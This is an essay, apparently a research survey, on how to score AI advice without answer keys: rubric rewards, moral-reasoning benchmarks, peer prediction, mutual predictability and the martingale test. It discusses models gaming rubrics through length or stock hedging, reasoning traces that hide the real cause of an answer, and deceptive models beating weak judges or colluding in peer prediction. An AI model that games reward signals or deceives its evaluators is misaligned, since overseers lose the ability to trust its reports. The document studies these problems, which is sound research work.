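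The table applies this to three answers. The "warm" answer tells the client to resign because nobody regrets time with family. The "list" answer lists every relevant consideration but recommends nothing. The "plan" answer recommends three months of unpaid leave, which the client can afford, while doctors find out how much care the parent will need. The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

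| Criterion | Weight | Warm | List | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers what care the parent needs, and for how long | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Considers whether the client can afford to lose the income | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Considers what the parent wants | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Considers options between staying and resigning | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says what the adviser doesn't know | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
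| Suggests when to review the decision | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids treating duty as settling the matter | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Advantage under GRPO | | −1.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Training on this rubric would favour the list, although the list hardly helps a client decide. The rubric's author forgot to require a recommendation. Adding "recommends a next step" as an essential criterion changes the rewards to 0.84 for the list and 0.78 for the plan. The list still scores higher because its points on other criteria make up for failing this one.

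Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this kind of compensation by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the others. The list would then get 0 and the plan 0.78.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and a smaller model judged the answers. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. Training with rubrics produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10.

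A further experiment, with 3,500 training questions taken from HealthBench itself, shows where such gains come from.

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
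| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped even without reference answers, so they may also help with questions that have no accepted answer, like the one about the parent. Rubrics based on a good answer helped more, but they are harder to get for wisdom than for medicine.

HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics in general. In a parallel science experiment, rubric training improved results by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a more independent check because it is a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

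Rubrics made of fixed, general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for the question. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark, instead of adding up the weights, gave the best results overall. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because a model struggles to predict the mistakes that a rubric should warn against.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues reported larger gains with rubrics written by experts. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 tasks, mostly business writing and planning, with 10 to 40 criteria each. On new tasks, the share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, which brought it within half a point of a model about 60 times larger that hadn't had this training. Its scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. On questions about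 images, Yu and colleagues' method improved scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone.

So training with rubric rewards works. But most of these criteria concern things a careful reader can verify, such as whether a schedule contains a clash or a dose is safe. None of the experiments tested whether training with a rubric makes a model's advice wiser.

### Scoring moral reasoning

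*MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. The main results are for "thinking traces", the notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

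Two experts who marked the same reasoning agreed well on whether it met each criterion (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). To test whether the benchmark favours one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

On average, the 14 models tested, all from 2025, met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 48% of those for logical process, which cover explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other. Scores had almost no correlation with results on mathematics, coding or general user preference. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had the same fault as the list in the worked example, often writing a detached analysis that recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps.

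Length affected these scores, as it did in the interviews with people. In three of five model families, the smallest model scored highest, apparently because it wrote longer traces and so met more criteria. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. Training on the uncorrected score would probably make a model's reasoning longer before making it better.

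### Displayed humility

The worked rubric gives 0.7 points, or 13% of the available reward, for saying what the adviser doesn't know. A model could earn those points by adding "I can't know your full situation" to every answer, without any change in its judgement.

Admissions of uncertainty are easy to produce. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how AI search agents handle evidence that conflicts with their prior beliefs. On one benchmark, adding a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted any uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%. Its accuracy score fell from 30.1 to 23.2, a drop that scoring for humility alone would have missed.

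A kinder interpretation is that the model had doubts all along and the instruction got it to report them. To tell real humility from a habit of hedging, a tester has to check whether the model expresses doubt where doubt is warranted. For one of their measures, Sun and colleagues include cases with no conflict, so an agent that reports conflicts everywhere loses marks for false alarms. This is only a partial safeguard, because if half the cases contained a conflict, an agent that always reported one would still score 67% on their combined measure of false alarms and missed conflicts.

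When a question will eventually have a known answer, a developer can do better by asking for a probability and applying a proper scoring rule, because hedging on everything then lowers the score. There is no such check for doubts about what the client should value.

### Written reasoning and the real cause of an answer

A model may also write sound reasoning that had little to do with its answer. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job to care for her father, and a tester changes only "daughter" to "son" in her question. If the advice changes from resigning to hiring a carer, and the model's reasoning doesn't mention the user's sex in either case, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The tester can also change a reason the model gives, such as the user's savings, and see whether the advice changes.

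*MoReBench* has indirect evidence on whether traces drive answers. If they do, models with better traces should tend to give better answers. Across the 14 models, the correlation between trace and answer scores was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither was statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because there were so few models and some companies release only a summary of the trace.

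Rewarding the trace could make the problem worse, because training would favour any wording that the judge scores highly, whether or not it affects the answer. A developer who wants to use traces to monitor a model has reason to leave them out of the reward.

Johnson and colleagues point out that people may have the same defect. On one view of the mind, people have no hidden reasons to report, and they make up their explanations afterwards from what they did. These explanations are often wrong but can still be useful, because someone who has stated a justification is under some pressure to act consistently with it later. If that view is right, developers can hope only for more useful after-the-fact explanations.

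This reply partly works for an adviser. A client can judge the argument about savings on its merits, whatever caused the model to write it. But if an unstated consideration also influenced the recommendation, the client has no chance to assess it.

### What the rubric's author missed

The client may have suffered violence from their parent as a child. No criterion in the worked rubric covers this, so an answer that ignored it could still earn full marks. Experts write rubrics with typical clients in mind, but people often want a wise adviser because their case isn't typical.

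Mehta and colleagues' rubric writers reduce such gaps by reading several answers and restating what the user wants before they write any criteria. In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

They also test the judge on each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct mark changes and checking that the judge's mark changes too. Under an early criterion against alliteration in poetry, the judge flagged "his heart". Yu and colleagues note that a marking error that only adds noise to an evaluation becomes an incentive once a model trains on it. The judge chosen for *MoReBench* scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with the human markers in its weakest category, which leaves plenty of errors for a model to exploit.

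A developer can check whether a model is learning the rubric instead of the skill by holding back some criteria from training. If the model improves only on the criteria that earn rewards, it is probably learning the rubric. This check won't reveal a consideration that nobody thought of, and it can't resolve a dispute about which criteria belong in the rubric. The example rubric penalises answers that treat duty as settling the matter, but many people believe that a child's duty to a parent does settle it. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* used a separate set of Chinese criteria alongside the Berlin ones.

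### Good reasoning and bad advice

An adviser could honestly satisfy even a complete rubric and still give bad advice. The worked rubric gives credit for considering how long the parent will need care. An adviser who expects three months and one who expects ten years both get that credit, although their clients may need opposite recommendations. The experts who argued for opposite conclusions in *MoReBench* scored the same, as the benchmark's designers intended, so the score can't help a client choose between two well-argued answers.

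For some dilemmas, the score should arguably depend on the reasoning and not on the choice. If resigning from a job and staying are both defensible, a score that favoured one would only impose the marker's values. Scoring the reasoning can still penalise a warm answer that defends its choice with a platitude.

That reply doesn't cover mistakes about facts. The length of the parent's illness will become known, so a developer can withhold the full reward from an answer that relies on a poor forecast of it. A rubric can also reward the adviser for raising the question of how much of a career the client should give up for those months or years, but it has no marks to give for the right answer.

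## Scores from consistency and agreement, without labels

Some methods score advice without a rubric or an answer key. They measure how well an answer fits other answers, which may come from other forecasters, other models, the same model on other questions, or the same model a few steps earlier in its reasoning. These methods can score thousands of answers in hours, but the scores may not track good judgement, or may stop tracking it after a model has trained on them.

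### Surrogate scoring rules

Suppose the client can't look up whether a bill passed but can ask a clerk, who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the client scores forecasts against the clerk's answers, the score is no longer proper. An adviser who thinks there is a 70% chance the bill passed gets the best expected score by reporting the chance that the clerk will say yes, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

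Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct for this. Let e₁ be the chance that the clerk says no when the bill passed, and e₀ the chance that the clerk says yes when it failed. If S(q, y) is an ordinary proper score, the corrected score is

- [(1 − e₀) · S(q, 1) − e₁ · S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the clerk says yes
- [(1 − e₁) · S(q, 0) − e₀ · S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the clerk says no

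A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the bill passed and 0.49 if it failed. With both error rates at 20%, the corrected score is (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.6, or −0.043, when the clerk says yes, and 0.623 when the clerk says no. If the bill passed, the adviser receives the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages 0.09. If it failed, the average is 0.49. These averages equal the original Brier scores, so the adviser again gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

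The correction makes each score noisier. If the true chance is 70%, the client needs about three times as many forecasts to match the precision of scoring with real outcomes, and about thirty times as many if the clerk errs 40% of the time. At a 50% error rate, the denominator is zero because the clerk's answers carry no information.

Without a clerk, the client can use the other advisers' forecasts. Liu and colleagues pick a peer at random and convert its forecast into a yes or a no, drawing "yes" with the probability the peer stated. They then estimate the error rates from how often peers agree. Suppose 40% of bills pass and each peer's answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. One peer will say yes for 44% of the bills, two peers will both say yes for 28%, and three peers will all say yes for 21%. Liu and colleagues prove that these three figures determine the base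 rate and both error rates, provided the client knows whether more than half of the bills pass. The client needs to know this because the same figures would arise if 60% of bills passed and the peers were wrong 80% of the time.

With enough peers and questions, each adviser's expected score is close to what they would get if scored against real outcomes, and each does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. This holds if the questions are similar, each adviser treats them all the same way, and the advisers' errors are independent given the true answers.

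Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human predictions with known answers. The correlation between forecasters' surrogate scores and their true Brier scores exceeded 0.8 in nine sets, while no rival method exceeded 0.8 in more than six. Half of the sets came from forecasting tournaments in which a majority vote was right 86% to 96% of the time, so peers' predictions were a good substitute for the truth in those sets.

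The method doesn't require a record of the true answer, but a true answer must exist. This is because the formula corrects for error rates, and an error rate is the chance that a report differs from the true answer.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses other people's answers without estimating how often they are wrong. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) introduces the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, while someone who thinks it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. So the person who can predict the other's answer probably knows more.

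The version for language models, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer a question.
2. Another model, called the expert although it may be very weak, gives the probability of one participant's answer.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and gives the probability again.
4. The second participant earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
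5. The roles rotate until every participant has helped to predict every other.

If an answer raises the expert's probability from 25% to 50%, its author earns 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the author loses 0.92. A developer can also score the expert's predictions logarithmically, so that the expert has a reason to state them honestly.

If all the models share the same prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score, though some may give the same one. For example, if every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well. This guarantee is weaker than the one for surrogate scoring rules, under which honesty is best even if the others lie. Qiu, Carroll and Allen also prove that honesty remains approximately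 an equilibrium among models with different priors, if the pool is large and drawn from a single population.

In the main training experiment, researchers made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to make the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair more likely. The expert that produced those scores had 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, and did better than when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly. Only one of the four participants that produced the training answers was told to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority.

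Another test used participants of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter expert. Across 85 subjects, the larger models tended to earn higher scores. Separate tests on models of up to 27 billion parameters compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Peer prediction became better at distinguishing the honest copies from the deceptive ones as the expert became weaker relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu, Carroll and Allen compare the expert to a juror. Honest testimony helps a weak juror more, and false testimony does more damage, because a weak juror has to rely on testimony where a capable one could work out most of the case alone.

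A developer who picked the strongest available expert could get a worse signal. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and whether an answer was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. (Correlations with a right-or-wrong mark tend to be low even for good scores, but that doesn't explain a negative one.) The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer training an adviser has more use for scores in the humanities than in mathematics, which already has answer keys.

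### Mutual predictability

A single model can also supply the agreement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For questions x with labels y, they add up

log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled questions).

Suppose the model's prompt labels the claim "lying is more harmless than honesty" as false and the reverse claim as true. The model will then predict "false" for "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and "true" for its reverse, because one idea of harmlessness explains all four labels.

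Labelling everything "true" would also make every label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues prevent this with simple logical rules, such as that A and B can't each be better than the other. Their algorithm starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the total score, and keeps other changes less and less often as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps can correct earlier ones.

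Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice for each pair) |
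| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

People got only 60% right on the last task, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which compares several such measures, extends mutual predictability to free text and finds that it tracks how users rank models in a public vote.

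The method can only find concepts the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, then used the method to label the better poem in each pair. The labels matched the reader's preferences no more often than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour poems that mention the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole set, so coherent answers are ones the model can describe briefly. The most coherent set can include answers that are less likely on their own. In the paper's example, mayonnaise is the less popular choice for burgers and for fries separately, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair.

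Their guarantee covers a developer who has some correct labels and chooses the answers that best combine fitting those labels with coherence. The strength of the guarantee depends on the probability that the pretrained model gives to the full set of right answers. With 10,000 labels, a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ guarantees an accuracy of about 80%, at 95% confidence, while 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ guarantees only about 37%. For training without labels, they offer a conjecture. Coherence draws only on what the model learned in pretraining, so a developer can rely on it only as far as that knowledge is good.

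### The martingale test

The fourth signal compares a model's belief before and after it reasons. A rational reasoner can't predict which way its belief will move on average. Suppose an adviser gives a venture a 60% chance of success and expects the evidence to move that to 90% or 30% with equal chance. The average is still 60%, so the adviser passes. An adviser whose estimate starts at 60% and ends up averaging 75% fails, because if they could expect to end up at 75%, they should have said 75% at the start. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale.

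A single change of mind can't reveal a failure, since the evidence may really have favoured the first view. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore look at many questions at once. They fit a straight line to the changes in belief,

change = M × starting belief + constant,

and call the slope M the Martingale Score. If M is positive, a model that starts with high confidence tends to move up relative to one that starts low, as people do when they read all evidence as support for what they already think. If M is 0.1 and a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, its reasoning widens the gap by 5 points on average.

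He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputes from a forum where people invite others to change their view, and on decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. A separate model read each piece of reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. Its average per reasoning step was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for the disputes and 0.09 for the papers. Telling models to think critically barely helped. Independent errors in measuring the starting belief would push M down, so they can't explain the positive values.

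In forecasting, the combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero had higher (worse) Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always predicting 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. He et al. acknowledge that they did not show the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

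Passing the test is necessary for rational belief but far from sufficient. An adviser who never changes their mind passes, and so does one who tosses a coin to move from 60% to either 90% or 30%. The score also misses some failures of the test. If an adviser's belief rose by 15 points whatever its starting value, the slope would be zero and all the drift would appear in the constant. He et al. suggest trying the score as a training objective, but it would be a poor one on its own because a model could score zero by ignoring evidence.

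### Errors that everyone shares

None of these scores can detect an error that all the answers share. Suppose the peers in the example about bills all read the same newspaper, which is wrong 20% of the time, and repeat what it says. Any one peer will say yes for 44% of the bills, and any two or three will all say yes for the same 44%. The equations then give an error rate of zero. The client will treat the newspaper's answers as the truth and mark down an adviser who correctly disagrees with them.

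Collusion has a similar effect in peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested four participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert and found that deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a much weaker expert, honest answers usually still scored higher.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on answers that share some pattern more striking than truth. The methods included some that read a model's internal activity and one related to Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute and is about as accurate, but not that algorithm itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered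 accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. When the task was to identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

These failures can go unnoticed, because developers use such methods when they have no answer key and so can't easily tell that a model has learned to sort statements by party. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many different predictors, but this helped only partly.

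One reply is that the models' shared beliefs are often right. The questions in the first row of Wen and colleagues' table were written to elicit popular misconceptions, and mutual predictability still recovered almost all the correct answers. In Qiu, Ismail and colleagues' theory, this requires the pretrained model to assign a high probability to the true answers taken together. However, Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data, which would make them easier than new ones.

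Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest using a large and diverse pool, ideally including people, to make shared mistakes and collusion less likely, though they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. Models trained on much the same text may share mistakes however many a developer collects. A developer can mix in questions with known answers and check whether the scores favor the correct ones. This protects against a general tendency to follow the crowd, but not against errors confined to the questions nobody can check.

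Expert labels have the same weakness, since experts can share a mistake. But a developer can ask experts for their reasons, while a coherent set of labels comes with none.

### What happens to the dissenter

A wise adviser is sometimes the only one who is right. Suppose nine out of ten advisers would tell a town that it is safe from floods, because they rely on thirty years of records. One adviser has found an account of a great flood two centuries ago. The expert gives a colleague a 90% chance of saying "safe". After reading one adviser's "safe", it raises this to 93%, and after reading a warning it lowers it to 63%. The adviser's peer prediction scores are then:

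| | The colleague says "safe" | The colleague warns |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser says "safe" | 0.03 | −0.36 |
| The adviser warns | −0.36 | 1.31 |

If she agrees with the expert that a colleague now has a 37% chance of warning too, she expects a score of 0.26 from an honest warning and −0.11 from saying "safe". If she found the only copy of the account in her attic and puts that chance at 1%, she expects −0.34 from warning and 0.03 from saying "safe". An honest warning has the higher expected score only if she puts the chance above about 19%. The guarantee assumes shared priors, and her private knowledge of how rare her evidence is breaks that assumption. Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge that someone who knows that only they have a piece of information has no incentive to report it.

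She can do better by explaining the disagreement. If she warns the town and adds that her colleagues will say "safe" because their records are too short, the expert may raise its probability to 99%, which earns her 0.10. The circles puzzle works the same way, since the person who knows the answer also knows the usual mistake. So peer prediction can reward a dissenter who understands why the others are wrong. This requires an expert that can follow the explanation, but in the experiments the method was most resistant to deception when the experts were very weak.

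Mutual predictability similarly gives an unusual answer a high score if it follows from the model's other answers and a low score if it doesn't. The martingale test doesn't penalise dissent, because it compares each adviser's view only with their own earlier view.

### When there may be no fact

Surrogate scoring rules no longer make sense for the question of whether a town should sacrifice its salt marsh. The equations might still return error rates, because they estimate any hidden yes-or-no variable that would explain why people agree. That variable might be whether the local newspaper supported the project, in which case an AI developer would be scoring advice against the newspaper's opinion while calling it truth.

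Peer prediction is less affected when a question has no correct answer, because its theorem concerns whether participants report their own answers honestly, not whether those answers are correct. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers have designed such methods for matters of taste, such as how people rank a film. A town could use one to find out what residents sincerely think of the marsh, but it would still have to decide whose opinion should count.

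In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described "reflective equilibrium", a method in ethics in which a person revises general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues present coherence optimisation as a related formal method. An adviser could use the idea to point out that a client who would refuse a 5% risk of bankruptcy in one case has accepted a 20% risk for a smaller gain in another. The client decides which judgement to revise.

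As a training signal for values, though, mutual predictability favours familiar combinations of opinion. A client who wants low taxes and strict protection for salt marshes may have a consistent outlook to which a pretrained model assigns low probability, just as it found no pattern in poems about the sun. The model may also be overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, hoping for confident scores on the mathematics and intermediate scores on the political claims. Every label-free method gave about equally confident scores to both.

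The martingale test holds up best, but its justification is weaker if no fact could make "the company should put its workers' security first" true. In that case, 60% isn't the probability of anything, and the argument that a reasoner should already hold the view it expects to reach is less compelling. A developer can still learn from the direction in which a model's views change. If its support for whichever side it first leaned towards grows by a predictable amount, whatever the arguments, its reasoning does little except make it more confident. He et al. found this habit strongest in the forum disputes, which of their three subjects are the most similar to the question of whether to stake the company.

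## Whether skill learned on checkable questions transfers

A developer who can't score the advice to stake the company can still score answers about votes, temperatures, proofs and computer programs, which all have ground truth. Models improve quickly at such tasks. The hope is that a model trained on them learns to reason well in general, so that people can rely on its judgement where nobody can check the answer.

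People make the same inference about each other. A board may trust a director's views on the company's purpose partly because her sales forecasts have been good, even though an excellent forecaster can have terrible priorities. The question of transfer matters for AI because progress has been uneven. Anthropic says models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. It uses the term "conceptual reasoning" for reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no verifiable answer, where one has to rely on argument.

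### The Carl plan

The researcher Carl Shulman set out the fullest version of this hope in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay on Forethought's site, calls it the "Carl plan" and considers it arguably the most promising way to get AI that reasons well about philosophy. The plan rests on three premises:

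1. Developers can train models to follow different "epistemic constitutions", which are sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories.
2. Questions with known answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, will show which constitution works best.
3. The constitution that works best on those questions also works best on questions that nobody can check.
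4. Therefore, people should trust what the winning models conclude about philosophy.

The first premise is close to current practice, since Anthropic trains models on written principles, using another model to judge which of two answers better follows a principle. Shulman's examples of epistemic rules include stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, and asking whether an argument would still seem good if the political sides were swapped. Such rules can make a measurable difference. According to Shulman, only about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, but studies that a journal accepted before anyone knew the results replicate roughly as reported.

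The second premise depends on a fair contest. Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because an enormous rulebook could contain the answers. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it failed. As a final check, he suggests testing the models on hard questions from the past, for example by seeing whether a system with only the data of 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. He concedes that history offers few independent tests of this kind, since correcting a model's forecast about quantum mechanics also reveals something about nuclear weapons.

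The third premise extends the plan to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog supports it with an analogy to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy. The general reasoning ability that resulted still lets us know things we can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. Shulman adds that moral disputes often contain false factual claims. For example, people once argued against admitting women to some profession because women didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to bar them. An AI that was good only at facts and logic would have rejected that argument.

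I find this second point more convincing than the first because it requires only that bad moral conclusions often depend on bad factual premises, not that any special skill at philosophy carries over. But it doesn't apply to disagreements that remain once people agree on the facts.

### Different domains, different reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of domain. In science, it may consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, it may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a model that reasons flawlessly from the wrong ones will reach consistent but mistaken conclusions.

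Suppose two constitutions differ only in how they treat intuitions about value. The first values a salt marsh at what people would pay to keep it, while the second gives some weight to the intuition that destroying it is wrong in itself. Models trained on the two constitutions could make identical forecasts of floods, damage and building costs, and so earn identical Brier scores. Yet they might give a town opposite advice about whether to build a flood barrier that would destroy the marsh. More forecasting questions wouldn't separate the models' scores, because the rule on which they differ never affects a forecast.

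Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan still gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. If models with excellent epistemic habits in every checkable domain can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see what else could assure us that a model had the right answers. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the training of superintelligent AI to remove some common sources of bad intuitions, such as people's tendency to neglect the scale of a problem they can't picture. People could also combine the views of several of the best models instead of trusting one winner.

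A commenter on Forethought's site disputed the claim that we have nothing better than extrapolating from scores. The commenter argued that if we know of a relevant difference between the domains, we can adjust for it by careful reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog conceded part of this and suggested also testing the models on philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. The commenter wanted more than extra test cases, because we can also ask whether the norms a model follows are plausible in themselves.

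I think the reader is right. In the marsh example, people can inspect the two rules about value and argue over them even though no score distinguishes them. But if people have to judge which norms are plausible, the plan's contest on checkable questions only narrows the options, and people make the final choice, with all the disagreement among experts that this involves.

Another reader rejected the idea that philosophy proceeds mostly without evidence. We are confident that stars go on existing after they leave the observable universe because our physics, which rests on many observations, implies it. This reader believes ethics works the same way. If so, that would help the Carl plan, because the two domains would be less different than the objection assumes.

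### Seven ways of not seeking truth

Researchers can already test whether training today's models on one kind of question improves them on another, though nobody can yet run Shulman's contest between superintelligent systems. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this across several kinds of judgement. It is part of the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, which starts from the observation that models can do mathematics and write code but can't do good philosophy.

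The study defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. If a chatbot trained on church texts in 1543 were asked about Copernicus's new theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, it could honestly answer that the theory is false, because it would believe whatever the Pope had announced. A truth-seeking chatbot would recognize that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and would check how well the theory predicts new ones.

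It is hard to say when a model should challenge its beliefs, so the study lists seven failures and explores ways to measure each.

| Failure | Typical sign | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing confusion | Technical detail hides a gap in the concepts | AI judge that uses debate |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | The answer omits a relevant fact that might offend | AI judge that uses debate |
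| Parroting common wisdom | The answer applies familiar ideas that barely fit the problem | AI judge that uses debate |
| Confirmation bias | Reasoning predictably strengthens the first opinion | The martingale test |
| Latent sycophancy | The user's opinion narrows the model's own reasoning | Change in the reasoning when the user states an opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Answers to different questions don't fit together | Mutual predictability |
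| Unfalsifiable claims | The answer is too vague to be wrong | None that worked |

In the last failed attempt, the researchers measured how much an answer helped another model predict outside information, such as web search results. Different predictor models disagreed, and the scores did not correlate with users' rankings of the models that gave the answers.

The judge for the first three failures was the best of about a dozen designs. After the researchers calibrated it on three examples that people had marked, its scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human marks on a set of hard conceptual questions. That is respectable, since the scores of two panels of human reviewers had a correlation of about 0.58 in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. But it leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in the human marks unexplained, and picking the best of a dozen designs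 tends to overstate how well that design performs. The researchers also warn that the correlation may not hold once a model trains against the judge.

### What transferred and what didn't

The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, scores on the other measures stayed the same or got worse, which is roughly what chance variation would produce if nothing transferred.

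Only two pairings of training and test showed substantial transfer, and in both the training and test were in the same domain. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up confusion about such questions, and training for accuracy in forecasting made their forecasts more consistent. None of the training methods compared improved forecasting accuracy.

A second test used prompts instead of training. The researchers gave about ten models various general instructions on how to think, and measured accuracy both in forecasting and in judging academic papers. The correlation between how much an instruction helped in one domain and how much it helped in the other was zero. It should have been positive if some instructions improve reasoning in general.

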